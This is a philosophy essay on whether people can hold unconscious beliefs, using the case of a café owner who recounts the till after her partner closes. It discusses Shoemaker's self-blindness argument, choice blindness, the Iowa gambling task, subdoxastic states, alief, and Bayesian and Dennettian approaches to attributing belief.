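Lee (2004), in *Finkelstein on the Distinction between Conscious and Unconscious Belief*, rejects the criterion as inadequate. Lee's own test is whether the holder *has* ascribed the belief to herself without relying on evidence about her behaviour. It excludes Moran's patient even more clearly, because all her self-ascriptions rest on such evidence. But it has an odd consequence for beliefs that people were once aware of and no longer are. Dana, for example, might have told a friend years ago, "I think he may be stealing", and since pushed the thought so far away that she sincerely denies it. Taken literally, Lee's definition makes her suspicion conscious because she once avowed it, whereas Finkelstein's makes it unconscious because she can't avow it now. Finkelstein's answer seems better.

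### Could a rational person be blind to all of their beliefs?

Moran's patient cannot avow one belief. The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker asked whether someone could lack ordinary access to *every* belief they have, and argued that no rational person could. He was attacking the idea that introspection is a kind of inner perception. The University of Notre Dame's *A guide to Shoemaker’s ‘Self-knowledge and inner sense’* (2004) explains that the things we perceive cause our perceptions of them, and typically exist whether or not anyone perceives them. If introspection works this way, people's beliefs cause their knowledge of those beliefs and could exist without it. There could then be "self-blind" people, who are as intelligent and rational as anyone else and understand what beliefs are, but can learn about their own only the way they learn about other people's.

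Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare call Shoemaker's main argument against this possibility "the George-argument". It relies on Moore's puzzle and runs roughly as follows.

1. Suppose that George is self-blind but has normal intelligence, rationality and concepts.
2. George can then see that it would be absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is."
3. So whenever he would say that it is raining, he will also say yes if someone asks whether he believes it.
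4. For similar reasons, he will talk about his beliefs wherever a normal person would, for example to help others understand his plans.
5. His behaviour is therefore the best possible evidence that he is aware of his beliefs.
6. So George is not self-blind after all.

The last step is the weakest. *Shoemaker, Self-Blindness and Moore's Paradox* (2003) objects that Shoemaker treats introspective awareness and self-knowledge as the same thing. George's behaviour may show that he knows what he believes, but not that he knows it by introspection. He might just be following a rule to say he believes whatever he takes to be true.

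According to the MIT OpenCourseWare notes, Shoemaker also argued that rational creatures revise their attitudes in response to new experiences to keep them consistent, and that they can't do this rationally unless they know what their attitudes are. One objection is that the revision could happen automatically. The reply is that some of it involves deliberate action, such as running another experiment, which makes sense only for someone who knows that her beliefs conflict.

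Fricke, in *Reasoning and self-Knowledge*, denies that people need to be aware of their beliefs to see that something is wrong with an inconsistent set of claims. This seems right. If one timetable has a train leaving at nine and another has it leaving at ten, a traveller can see that at least one is wrong and ring the station while thinking only about the train, not about her beliefs.

Even if Shoemaker is right about self-blindness, his argument does not rule out isolated unconscious beliefs. George is already prepared to say that it is raining, which is why he says that he believes it. Dana is not prepared to say that her partner may be stealing, so the argument gives her no reason to say that she believes it. Shoemaker himself later limited the link between belief and self-knowledge to "available" beliefs, meaning those that a person is ready to assent to, reason from and act on. Dana's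 suspicion, if she has one, is not available. Parrott (2017), in *Self-Blindness and Self-Knowledge*, adds more generally that a person's beliefs and her beliefs about them could be distinct even if self-blindness is impossible.

Some philosophers defend the stronger claim that an *ideally* rational thinker would know all of her beliefs. The Brains Blog's *Book Symposium* (2021) on Smithies's work includes an apparent counterexample, in which someone believes something but has misleading evidence, perhaps from memory, that she doesn't believe it. It can then seem rational for her to deny having the belief. Smithies replies that this is rational only by standards that allow for human limitations. His critic answers that it is then unclear what we can learn from the argument about the self-knowledge of people like us. Someone who thinks Dana has an unconscious suspicion can accept that an ideally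 rational café owner would not have one.

### Mistaken explanations of one's own choices

Psychologists usually test for unawareness by comparing what people do with what they say. If a factor affects people's behaviour but is missing from their reports, researchers conclude that those people are unaware of it. Newell and Shanks (2014) reviewed this research in *Unconscious influences on decision making* and argued that it provides little convincing evidence of unconscious influences on decisions, mainly because researchers have measured awareness badly.

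Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson persuaded many psychologists to accept such influences. They argued in 1977 that people have little insight into the causes of their behaviour. In one experiment, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but people chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. None mentioned position when explaining their choice. They talked about things like quality, and when the researchers asked directly whether position had affected them, they denied it.

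Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own behaviour using general theories about why people do things, and are rarely more accurate than an outside observer. This conclusion now looks too strong, because Newell and Shanks cite several later studies in which people's own reports predicted their responses better than observers did.

They also dispute the stockings result, following an objection Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller made in 1978. People usually look at the items from left to right. Suppose a shopper compares each pair with the previous one and switches her preference to the new pair if it seems no worse. Since all the pairs are the same, she will end up preferring the one on the right. Her choice then rests on a judgement of quality, as she says, and position matters only because it determines the order in which she looks. To show that she was unaware of how she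 chose, the researchers would have had to ask about the comparisons, which they did not do.

Whoever is right about the shoppers, none of them seems to have had an unconscious *belief*. They believed that one pair was better and said so, though they may not have known where this belief came from. Newell and Shanks give the example of someone who orders spinach because she thinks it is healthy, but has forgotten that her mother told her so. She is still aware of the belief. Similarly, if Dana says "I don't know why I count on those nights", she shows that she can't explain her behaviour, but she could be equally puzzled if the cause were a habit rather than a belief.

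In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues tested whether people would defend choices they had not made. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph, and on some trials asked for reasons. On three of these trials, he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the switches. When they missed a switch, they gave reasons for preferring the face they had just rejected, and some mentioned features, such as earrings, that appeared only in the rejected photograph. The same group later reported a similar effect with shoppers who had chosen between jams and between teas.

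Johansson and colleagues called this effect "choice blindness". It shows that people can invent reasons for their choices without realising it, so if Dana says that she recounts because she likes tidy accounts, she could be sincere but wrong. But it isn't good evidence that people are wrong about their current beliefs. Participants holding the switched photograph may look at it afresh and find the woman attractive. They have then made up their minds again, as Moran would put it, and are mistaken about their earlier choice.

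### The Iowa gambling task

The Iowa gambling task is a more direct test, because it looks at both what people do and whether they know something that would justify it. Participants choose 100 cards, one at a time, from four decks. Every card in two of the decks pays $100, and every card in the other two pays $50, but some cards also carry losses. After these losses, players lose an average of $25 per card from the $100 decks and gain $25 per card from the $50 decks. Participants are not told any of this and have to learn which decks are good.

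Antoine Bechara and colleagues (1997) stopped participants after 20 cards, and then after every ten more, to ask what they knew and felt about the game. The researchers reported that participants began to choose well in a "prehunch" period, before they could say anything useful about the decks. Participants reached the next stage, a "hunch" that some decks were better, after 50 cards on average, and nobody reached it before card 30. If this is right, participants acted on something like a belief that certain decks were good before they were aware of believing it.

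The behavioural half of this claim is weak. Newell and Shanks point out that the preference for good decks in the prehunch period was not statistically significant. Two later teams that repeated the experiment with the same questions did not find even a slight preference.

One of those teams, Tiago Maia and James McClelland (2004), also tried better questions on a separate group. They asked participants to rate each deck on a numerical scale and explain the rating, to estimate how much they would win or lose over ten cards from each deck, and to name the deck they would choose if they could use only one. When first asked, at card 20, 80 per cent gave their highest rating to a good deck and 85 per cent named a good deck as their only choice. With the original open questions, nobody counted as having even a hunch at that point.

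Since two of the four decks were good, someone guessing would name a good one half the time. If everyone who did not know was guessing, a result of 85 per cent would mean that about 70 per cent knew. Most participants would still have had some awareness much earlier than Bechara and colleagues had thought. In several other experiments that Newell and Shanks describe, people rated the good decks higher before they started choosing them more often. If an unconscious belief were guiding their choices, we would expect roughly the opposite.

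Bechara and colleagues also cited sweating as evidence. Their participants' skin responses became larger before choices from bad decks, which they interpreted as an emotional warning that steers people unconsciously. But in a later study by Klemens Gutbrod and colleagues, people chose well from about card 40, while their skin responses did not distinguish between the decks until about card 80, too late to explain the earlier choices. Another team found skin responses as early as card 30, but even its participants showed awareness at least as early as they showed a preference.

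### What can look like unawareness

Newell and Shanks give four requirements for a good measure of awareness, and a test that fails any of them can make an aware person look unaware. The measure should be *reliable*, meaning that things that don't affect the behaviour, such as a wish to make a good impression, don't affect the report either. It should be *relevant*, meaning that it asks about the information people used. It should be *immediate*, because people forget. And it should be *sensitive*, meaning that it gives people the best chance to retrieve what they know, for example by showing them the same cues that guided their behaviour.

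Insincerity makes a person's reports unreliable. Participants in a card game have little reason to hide what they think of a deck, but Dana has good reason not to accuse her business partner in front of other people. If she would say something different in confidence, her denial that she distrusts him is no evidence that she is unaware of her distrust. Insincerity may also be harder to define than it seems. Unnsteinsson argues that unconscious states can determine whether an utterance is sincere. If so, Dana's "I trust him" might be insincere without her knowing it. For testing awareness, it seems better to count her as sincere if she is saying what she thinks she believes, since otherwise no sincere denial could conflict with an unconscious belief.

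Poor questions can make honest people seem unaware of what they believe. In a study by Jonathan Evans and colleagues (2003), participants learned over 80 to 100 trials to predict from test results whether fictional candidates would suit a job. They then made 40 more predictions without feedback before rating how relevant each test had been. In one experiment, their ratings distinguished relevant from irrelevant tests in just one of three tasks, and the researchers concluded that the learning had been largely unconscious. David Lagnado and colleagues (2006) asked people after *every* prediction in a similar task how much they had relied on each cue. These ratings closely matched the cues' influence on their predictions, which suggests that the earlier participants may have forgotten or mixed up what they had once known.

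Repeatedly asking people for ratings could make them decide more consciously. Lagnado and colleagues found that people who gave no ratings were equally accurate. This suggests that the ratings didn't change how people decided, but it isn't conclusive, because people can reach the same accuracy by different methods.

The form of the question also matters, because people may be unable to describe how they make a decision but able to recognise a description of it. In a study by Clare Harries and colleagues (2000), doctors decided whether to prescribe drugs to 130 hypothetical patients, using 13 pieces of information about each. Ten months later, the researchers showed each doctor 12 bar charts of how much weight different doctors had given to each piece of information, and asked which three looked most like their own. The doctors included their own chart 48 per cent of the time, compared with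 the 25 per cent expected by chance. This is far from full insight, but the researchers might not have detected it if they had only asked the doctors to describe their method.

Low confidence is the hardest thing to distinguish from unawareness, because people who half-know something often say they don't know it. Ran Hassin and colleagues (2007) flashed either an Israeli flag or a scrambled version of it for 16 milliseconds before asking Israelis about politics, and found that the flag affected their answers and later their votes. Participants did no better than chance when asked which image they had seen. But as Newell and Shanks point out, someone who glimpsed the flag might still say "scrambled" if she was not sure. Michael Pratte and Jeffrey Rouder (2009) found that people identified barely visible images better when the researchers mixed in easy ones, apparently because a long run of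 very hard trials discourages people.

To avoid relying on verbal reports, Navindra Persaud and colleagues (2007) had players of a version of the gambling task bet £10 or £20 on each choice. Players chose the good decks reliably from about card 40 but did not bet more on them until about card 70. The researchers inferred that, for the roughly 30 cards in between, players relied on knowledge they were not aware of. But a cautious person may bet low on something she consciously believes. When Emmanouil Konstantinidis and Shanks (2013) removed the effect of players' dislike of losses, the bets closely followed the choices.

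These criticisms show that many experiments failed to establish unawareness, but not that people are always aware of what guides them. Sher and Winkielman (2014) accept that the evidence is only as good as the measure of what people can report, but think that Newell and Shanks understate the evidence. They add that, given how the mind is organised, we should expect people sometimes to process information they can't report. In their reply, Shanks and Newell object to assuming that decisions are unconscious until someone proves otherwise. We can assess people's denials of awareness without settling who has the burden of proof. A denial is weaker evidence of unawareness the more likely it is that someone who was aware would have given the same answer. In the gambling task, people who were aware were evidently quite likely to give that answer to the open questions, so the denials were weak evidence.

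A more sensitive test, however, may count people as aware when they are not. If they have to choose an answer even when they feel they are guessing, unconscious information might guide the guess. Crane thinks that conscious thoughts have more definite contents than the unconscious outlook behind them. If he is right, a precise question might also lead someone to form a precise opinion she did not have before.

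None of these tests distinguishes avowing a belief from reporting it, either. A player who says that a deck is good may be thinking about its payoffs, or may have noticed that she keeps choosing it. The distinction is unimportant for most purposes but crucial in the case of Moran's patient. So a good test of Dana would also include asking her how she arrived at her answers.

Someone she trusts could ask her in private, just after a recount, how likely the till was to be short that night, and ask again on nights when her partner was not closing. If she thought about him and answered one in ten for his nights and one in a hundred for the others, she would have a mild suspicion that she had been aware of all along and that blunter questions would have missed. If she gave a higher number for his nights only because she had noticed that she recounts after he closes, she would be like Moran's patient.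 If she gave the same low number for every night but still recounted only after he closed, her denial would be much harder to explain by tact, a bad question or a lack of confidence.

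## States that guide behaviour without being beliefs

Suppose Dana gives a trusted friend the same low number every night but still recounts the till only when her partner has closed. Something she is unaware of is probably making her do it. It may be a belief that her partner could be stealing, but people's behaviour also depends on many inner states that do not seem to be beliefs.

Augusto (2010), in *Accommodating unconscious beliefs*, would disagree, because he claims that all action beyond mere reflex rests on a belief, conscious or unconscious. On his view, people eat because they come to believe that they are hungry and need food, not because of the hunger itself. But he also counts a disposition to act in a certain way as a belief, which makes his claim close to true by definition. If Dana's tendency to recount is enough for her to have a belief, attributing the belief to her doesn't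 explain why she recounts.

### Subdoxastic states

In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, Stich (1978) used the word "subdoxastic" for states that help to produce beliefs but are not beliefs. One of his examples is grammar. If you show people a few grammatical sentences and a few ungrammatical ones, they can sort new sentences consistently, but they can't say how they do it. Presumably something in them stores information about the grammar of their language. Stich doubted that speakers store it as a set of rules, but he assumed this to keep the example simple.

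Béla Julesz's experiments on depth perception provide another example. Julesz showed people two copies of a random pattern of black and white dots, one to each eye. When the copies were identical, the pattern looked flat. When he moved a section of one copy sideways, that section appeared in front of or behind the rest, depending on the direction. The only cue to depth was the small difference between the two images, so the visual system must register it. Yet people could say only that some dots looked nearer.

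The philosopher Gilbert Harman had argued that states like these are beliefs. He thought that people infer how far away things are from the stimulation of their retinas, and that they use this stimulation as they use beliefs in inference. Stich agrees that perception may involve something very like inference, but concludes that states other than beliefs can take part in it. He also points out that Harman could not say *what* the perceiver believes. It can't be something about her retina, since most people know nothing about their retinas. Vision scientists can avoid this difficulty by attributing the information to a part of the person. Drayson explains in *The fragmented mind* that a theory can describe a child's visual system as representing the difference between two retinal images without implying that the child has any idea what a retinal image is.

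According to Stich, two features distinguish beliefs from subdoxastic states. The first is access. People are normally conscious of their beliefs, and a cooperative adult will report them if asked. The second is inferential integration. Beliefs are "inferentially promiscuous", which means that almost any belief can help to produce almost any other, given suitable further beliefs.

Suppose you believe that if a certain rule of grammar is correct, then the linguist Noam Chomsky is mistaken. If you also believe the rule, you will probably conclude that he is. But if the rule is only stored in the part of your mind that processes language, you won't draw this conclusion, even though you follow the rule whenever you speak. Beliefs have just as little influence on subdoxastic states. An optician could convince you that a dot falls slightly nearer your nose on one retina than on the other, but that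 belief would not put your visual system into the state that registers the difference.

### Is access or integration more important?

If a belief had to be accessible, Dana's suspicion would not be a belief, and nor would any other unconscious belief in the disputed sense. Stich avoids this result by making an exception for the beliefs that psychoanalysts describe. On his view, a state can be an inaccessible belief if some mechanism is actively blocking the usual route to awareness. But then we would have to know whether Dana has such a mechanism before we could say whether she has the belief, and we can't determine that from her counting.

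Another of Stich's examples suggests that integration matters more than access. E. H. Hess showed men two almost identical photographs of a woman, one of which he had retouched to enlarge her pupils. The men regularly found her more attractive in the retouched photograph but generally couldn't identify any difference. Some of them might have noticed the pupils if Hess had asked, so it isn't clear that they lacked access. Stich is still reluctant to say that they believed all along that the pupils were larger. He thinks the question would have led them to form a new belief, whereas asking someone for her mother's maiden name brings back an old one. The state that registered the pupils was also isolated from the men's other beliefs, so a man who noticed that her earlobes were bigger too would not have concluded that several of her features were bigger.

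Smithies defends access in a blog post with the same title as Stich's article, *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*. He observes that it is irrational to have inconsistent beliefs, but not to deny a rule of grammar that one's own language system follows. He thinks only access to consciousness can explain this difference, and he tests the idea by imagining cases in which access or integration is present without the other.

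In one case, someone is disposed to judge that the rule is correct, and believes that if it is, Chomsky is mistaken, but doesn't conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. Smithies says she is irrational, and so must believe the rule even though this belief is not integrated with her others. This seems right, and it means that failing to draw an inference doesn't prove that someone lacks a belief. In the other case, someone concludes that Chomsky is mistaken but would not judge that the rule is correct if she considered it. Smithies says she is irrational too, because she relies on something she wouldn't accept, and he infers that her hidden state is not a belief.

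The second inference is less convincing. Suppose Dana sincerely denies any suspicion but keeps finding reasons not to give her partner access to the bank account. Smithies could say that she is irrational because nothing she believes supports what she does. But someone who attributes an unconscious suspicion to her could say that she is irrational because her beliefs about her partner conflict. Since both views can explain her irrationality, we can't use it to decide between them.

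Smithies also argues that inaccessible states can't justify beliefs. If they could, he says, someone might be justified in believing something absurd, like "He may be stealing, and I have no justification for believing that he may be." Even if Smithies is right, a state can produce conclusions and actions without justifying them, and we want to know what produces Dana's recounts.

Integration is therefore more useful than access here, because it doesn't rule out unconscious belief in advance. Still, Stich suspected that the two usually go together for a reason, though he couldn't say what it was. If a single mechanism makes a state available to both general reasoning and awareness, beliefs that are integrated but inaccessible may be rare.

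### Tacit beliefs

A tacit belief is one that a person has never considered but would readily derive from her other beliefs. For example, most people believe that zebras do not wear overcoats, though few have ever thought about it.

Representationalists have no obvious way to describe such beliefs. Even if beliefs are sentences stored in the mind, people probably don't store one about zebras and overcoats and another about zebras and top hats. They may form these beliefs only when someone asks, or believing something may include being ready to derive it. The problem is smaller if some beliefs are more like maps. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, moving a mountain on a map automatically changes its distance from everything else on the map. Someone with a mental map could represent all of these distances without storing each one separately.

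However we describe them, tacit beliefs are not unconscious in the disputed sense, because people can discover them just by considering the question. People will readily say that zebras don't wear overcoats if you ask them, but Dana denies what she supposedly believes when you ask whether her partner might be stealing.

Some consequences of people's beliefs are much harder to derive. Drayson notes that formal models of belief often treat people as believing *everything* that follows from their beliefs, including things they have too little time or memory to work out. These hard-to-derive consequences are not good examples of unconscious belief either. A student who accepts the axioms of arithmetic can't use a difficult theorem to decide anything until she proves it or learns it from someone else, so there is no reason to think that a state representing the theorem guides what she does.

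People can also miss easy consequences of what they believe. In an example from the philosopher David Lewis, someone believes that Nassau Street runs roughly east to west, that the nearby railway runs roughly north to south, and that the two are roughly parallel. These can't all be true, but she may not notice if she uses different beliefs in different situations. Similarly, Dana might know which nights the till was short last spring, and know who closed on those nights, without putting the two together. That would be a missed inference rather than a hidden suspicion, but it wouldn't explain why she recounts the till on his nights.

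### Aliefs

The Grand Canyon Skywalk is a glass walkway that extends 70 feet from the canyon's rim, thousands of feet above the ground. When it opened in 2007, a reporter saw one visitor clutching the side with one hand and a security guard's arm with the other. In *Alief and Belief*, Gendler (2007) argues that visitors like her believe the walkway is safe, since otherwise they wouldn't step onto it, but also "alieve" that it is dangerous.

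In Gendler's paradigm cases, an alief is a mental state that links a representation, a feeling and a readiness to act, so that they tend to become active together. Something in a person's surroundings or in her own mind sets it off, with or without her awareness. On the Skywalk, the sight of the drop comes with fear and an impulse to retreat. In *Alief in Action (and Reaction)* (2008), Gendler describes an alief more simply as an innate or habitual tendency to respond to an apparent stimulus in a particular way.

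Another of her examples comes from the psychologist Paul Rozin and his colleagues. They gave people a piece of good chocolate fudge, then offered them two more pieces of the same fudge, one shaped like a disc and the other like realistic dog faeces. People were strikingly reluctant to eat the second, though they knew it was the same fudge. Gendler gives the content of their alief as "Filthy object! Contaminated! Stay away!"

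Gendler argues that doubt, forgetting and self-deception can't explain these reactions. People hesitate even while thinking about the fact that the food is clean, and they readily say that it is. The reactions also persist when the stakes are high. The philosopher H. H. Price had described people who avoid walking under ladders but forget their scruples when they are about to miss a train, whereas Gendler says she would cross a glass bridge to save her child but would still shudder.

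Critics doubt that a single kind of state explains all of these cases. Albahari (2013), in *Alief or belief*, describes Gendler as trying to use one new category to explain every such conflict between what people endorse and what they do or feel. Kwong (2012), in *Resisting Aliefs*, argues that ordinary beliefs and desires can fully explain many of Gendler's cases. For example, someone might not want to put anything that looks like faeces in her mouth, even if she believes it is clean.

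Another difficulty is that one part of an alief can cause another. Nagel (2011), in *Gendler on alief*, points out that the sight of the drop causes the anxiety, which then makes people hesitate, so we may learn more by studying how the parts affect one another than by naming the whole bundle. Nagel allows that the name could still be useful if aliefs work in a distinctive way. Gendler does say that they can produce behaviour without the help of a desire and that, unlike beliefs, they are not supposed to track the truth.

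Gendler's examples differ a good deal. Once, when she had left her wallet at home, she borrowed cash from a friend and began searching her bag for the wallet to put it in, while explaining that she didn't have it. This looks like a habit and need not involve much feeling, whereas fear is central to the Skywalk case. She accepts that some aliefs may lack an obvious feeling or a readiness to act, but the more exceptions she allows, the less we learn from calling something an alief. The word seems most useful as a label for reactions that persist despite what people believe, whatever causes them.

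### Associations and habits

Some of these reactions may depend on associations. If two ideas are associated, thinking of one tends to bring the other to mind, as with "salt" and "pepper". This link is neither true nor false, whereas the belief that salt is cheaper than pepper represents the world as being a certain way and could be mistaken. The belief can also serve as a premise in an argument. As *Against Alief* explains, an association can only lead from one thought to the next, and such a sequence is neither valid nor invalid.

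An association also doesn't specify how the ideas are related. Dana may associate her partner with theft because she thinks he steals, because someone once robbed him on his way to the bank, or because he caught a shoplifter last year. The same two ideas are linked in each case, but she believes something bad about him only in the first. Thoughts of theft whenever he closes could make her uneasy enough to recount the till even if she had no suspicion of him.

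In another experiment by Rozin and his colleagues, participants watched an experimenter pour sugar from the same container into two bottles. They then chose which bottle would get the label "sucrose, table sugar" and which would get "not sodium cyanide, not poison". They were reluctant to have a drink made with sugar from the bottle with the second label. Believing that a bottle does not contain cyanide is no reason to avoid it. But if people associate the word "cyanide" with danger, seeing it could put them off even with "not" in front of it.

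*Against Alief* objects that a mere association can't explain this kind of behaviour. Gendler describes the alief as "cyanide, dangerous, avoid", but these linked ideas do not specify *what* to avoid, and participants were wary of one particular drink. If the alief represents that drink as dangerous, its content could be true or false, and it is no longer clear how it differs from a belief. Feelings and urges don't set it apart, since beliefs can come with them too, as the belief that there is a tiger in your bed surely would. Gendler could perhaps reply that participants felt uneasy while looking at that drink, and that this was enough to put them off it. But this would be a poor explanation if they kept avoiding the same drink after someone had moved it and taken the label away.

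Associations can affect judgements as well as behaviour. The philosopher Madva describes Madeleine, who picks up dispositions against a man called Bob from words that flash past too quickly for her to recognise. If she interviewed him for a job, she would sit further away, make less eye contact and dwell on the weaknesses in his résumé. She would also be more likely to think that he will end up in jail. So a state that produces a judgement may not have been a belief with the same content beforehand.

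A habit links a situation to an action, and it doesn't have to represent anything as true. Perhaps Dana's partner was bad at arithmetic when he joined the café, so she started recounting after his shifts and never stopped. This would explain why she recounts only after his shifts, which a general policy of caution could not. She may also have forgotten how the habit began, and so be unaware of why she recounts.

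### Using integration as a test

We can test whether a state is integrated by giving the person a new belief or goal and seeing whether her behaviour changes as it would if she believed the content. A rule of grammar fails this test, as the example about Chomsky shows. The belief about zebras passes easily. If you tell a child that a club admits only animals in overcoats, she can work out that it won't admit zebras. Passing the test is evidence that someone has a belief, but not that she is unaware of it.

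A visitor who believed that the Skywalk was dangerous would presumably warn other people and call her children back. An alief need not have these effects. Gendler suspects that she herself would have to close her eyes to cross a similar bridge. Closing her eyes might calm an alief, but it would not reassure someone who believed that the glass was about to break.

The participants who avoided the sugar labelled "not sodium cyanide" presumably would not have used it to kill rats, though they might have if they had believed it was cyanide. Gendler kept reaching for her wallet, but she did not conclude that she could pay for her own hotel, though she would have if she had believed the wallet was in her bag.

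Dana's case would be clearer if the café stopped taking cash and her partner could steal only by issuing false refunds. Her habit of counting banknotes would then have no banknotes to apply to. If she started checking refunds on his nights, offered to collect a large payment that he would normally collect, and put off giving him the password to the new account, a suspicion of theft would explain this better than a habit would. An association with theft might make her check more things, but it would be less likely to lead her to the places where *he* could take money. We would still need to rule out that she merely finds him irritating, or that her unconscious mind does not divide neatly into beliefs and desires, as Crane and Farkas suggest.

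The test separates beliefs from other states only by degree, because no state combines with every other. Vision scientists say the visual system assumes that light comes from above. It uses this assumption to work out the shapes of countless shaded objects, but the assumption doesn't affect where people put lamps. It would look highly integrated if we only counted the inferences it is used in, so their variety matters too. Ordinary beliefs can also be isolated, like the ones about Nassau Street. Stich says only that subdoxastic states are "largely" isolated, and he doesn't say how integrated a state must be to count as a belief.

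*Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* argues that the states behind what people say and the states behind what they do both meet such standards imperfectly, so neither has a better claim to be belief. Dana's avowed trust in her partner falls short of them, as her suspicion does. If she believes he is honest and would rather not spend her evenings counting money, she ought to conclude that she can go home.

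## What behaviour can show about belief

Nobody can observe Dana's suspicion directly, if she has one. Her accountant would have to infer it from what she does, much as a doctor infers an infection from a fever and a rash. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation. In Dana's case, it goes roughly like this:

1. Dana recounts the till whenever her partner has closed, and on no other night.
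2. Someone who believed that he might be stealing, and who wanted to keep her money, would probably do the same.
3. The rival explanations either make this pattern less probable or were much less plausible to begin with.
4. The suspicion also predicts things that nobody has looked for yet, and some of these predictions come true.
5. So Dana probably has a state with the content that her partner may be stealing.

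The fourth premise matters because it is easy to invent an explanation for behaviour that you have already seen.

### The calculation for Dana

Some invented numbers show how the inference works. Suppose the accountant knows that Dana often recounts the till but has not yet checked which nights she does it. Dana sincerely denies any suspicion, and most business partners are honest, so the accountant puts the probability that suspicion explains the recounts at only 0.2, compared with 0.5 for habit and 0.3 for a wish for tidy accounts. These starting probabilities are called priors.

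Then the accountant looks at the calendar and estimates how likely she would be to recount only on her partner's nights under each explanation. A suspicion of him would very probably have this effect, so the accountant puts the chance at 0.8. A habit could have formed around many other sets of nights, and a wish for tidy accounts should lead her to recount every night, so each of these gets 0.1. To find the new probabilities, or posteriors, the accountant multiplies each prior by the corresponding chance and divides by the sum of these products, 0.24.

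| Explanation | Prior | Chance of the pattern | Prior × chance | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicion | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | about 0.67 |
| Habit | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | about 0.21 |
| Tidy accounts | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | about 0.13 |

Suspicion was the least likely explanation and is now the likeliest, though there is still about one chance in three that it is wrong.

The result depends heavily on what the accountant knows about the rival explanations. If Dana's partner was bad at arithmetic when he joined the café, a habit of recounting after his shifts is much less surprising. Raising its chance of producing the pattern from 0.1 to 0.4 makes habit the best explanation, at about 0.51, while suspicion falls to 0.41. The accountant may also have left out an explanation, such as that Dana merely finds her partner irritating and redoes his work. If we give irritation a prior of 0.2, taking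 0.1 each from habit and tidiness, and a 0.6 chance of producing the pattern, suspicion drops to about 0.47 and irritation gets 0.35.

New predictions can make up for some of this uncertainty. Suppose the accountant goes back to the original three explanations, and the café stops taking cash. He thinks there is a 0.6 chance that Dana will start checking refunds on her partner's nights if she suspects him, and a 0.05 chance if she doesn't. If she starts checking, the probability that she suspects him rises from 0.67 to 0.96. If she doesn't start checking, it falls to about 0.46.

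Even 0.96 would only be the probability that Dana has a state with this content. The state might not be a belief, since a state can represent a danger without being well enough integrated with her other beliefs and goals to count as one. The accountant also can't learn from the calendar whether Dana is unaware of the state, because a woman who consciously suspected her partner and hid it would recount on exactly the same nights. If the accountant thought a conscious but hidden suspicion was three times as likely as an unconscious one before seeing the calendar, the accountant should still think so afterwards. Only evidence about what Dana would say, and how she would arrive at it, could change that ratio.

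### Trading beliefs against desires

The second premise of the inference had to combine a belief with a desire, because a belief can lead to almost any action when paired with a suitable desire. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm used this point in 1957 against behaviourists, who hoped to define mental states by the behaviour those states produce.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block gives the example of someone who wants an ice cream cone. She will take the one you hold out to her only if she realises what it is, and not if she thinks it is a tube of axle grease offered as a joke. She may also refuse it because she would rather not owe you a favour. A behaviourist therefore can't say what a desire for ice cream makes people do without mentioning their beliefs, or what a belief makes them do without mentioning their desires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy,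 this objection helped to persuade most later dispositionalists to let their definitions of belief mention other mental states.

Chisholm was objecting to a kind of definition, but his point also makes it hard to find out what Dana believes. She might believe that her partner is honest but bad at arithmetic, and want the staff to get the right tips. She might believe he is honest and want records that would prove it to an investor. She could also believe that he secretly *adds* money to the till, and want to know how much she owes him.

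Even if we knew that Dana cared only about losing money, her counting would not show how strongly she suspects her partner. If she values the time it takes to recount at £5, a one in ten chance of finding £50 missing would just justify the effort, and so would a one in a hundred chance of finding £500 missing.

We can learn more by varying the stakes. Suppose Dana recounts the takings after her partner closes only if they are above £200, and after an employee closes only on the few nights when they are above £2,000. If a thief would take the same share of the takings in either case, and Dana minds losing a pound equally whoever takes it, she is acting as though theft is ten times as likely when her partner closes. We don't need to know how much she cares about money to work this out, because she cares about it equally in both cases.

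But perhaps she would mind being robbed by a partner more than by an employee. We could test this by supposing that an insurer refunds anything stolen. If she then stopped recounting, that would suggest that she had only been worried about the money, whereas if she continued, she might be worried about betrayal. Either worry would involve thinking that he might steal. If she just found him irritating, we would expect her to also redo work of his that gives him no chance to steal, such as cleaning the coffee machine. If she only thought that he was bad at arithmetic, she would presumably relax once he started using a calculator.

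How Dana acts after a change in what she wants can also help show whether she suspects theft or just has a habit of counting. If she decided that she would like to run the café alone, a suspicion of theft would give her a reason to do something new, such as leaving marked banknotes in the till, but a habit of counting would not.

None of these tests excludes every alternative, because any belief can be made to fit the behaviour by assuming a strange enough desire, but the desire has to be stranger with each test. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, borrows a comparison with codebreaking from the computer scientist John McCarthy. A few words of a coded message may make sense under several unrelated decodings, but the longer the message, the less likely it is that two of them will work. Dana's recounts are like a very short message, however many months they continue, because they are all the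 same.

### Is successful prediction enough?

Suppose the accountant keeps correctly predicting what Dana will do in new situations by assuming that she suspects her partner. For Dennett, there may be nothing more to find out about whether she does.

An observer who takes Dennett's "intentional stance" works out what an agent ought to want, and what it ought to believe given its interests and what it has been exposed to, and uses these to predict its behaviour. Dennett claims that anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and in detail this way is a believer, and that its beliefs are the ones we attribute to it in the interpretation that best predicts its behaviour.

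Dennett argues that this does not mean that everything we can describe as having beliefs really has them. We could describe the lectern he is speaking from, for example, as believing that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wanting to stay there. That description correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but we already knew it would, so we gain no predictive power by attributing beliefs to it.

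Attributing beliefs and desires to people makes their behaviour much easier to predict. Dennett imagines Martians who can predict everything humans do from physics alone. A woman on the phone repeats aloud that the caller will be home within the hour and is bringing the boss to dinner, then asks for a bottle of wine. Any human listener could predict that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle in it. The Martians could predict this only by calculating an enormous number of physical interactions, including the braking that prevents a crash on the way, and the human's success would look like magic to them. Dennett concludes that beliefs and desires pick out a real pattern in behaviour, which the Martians would miss if they thought only about particles.

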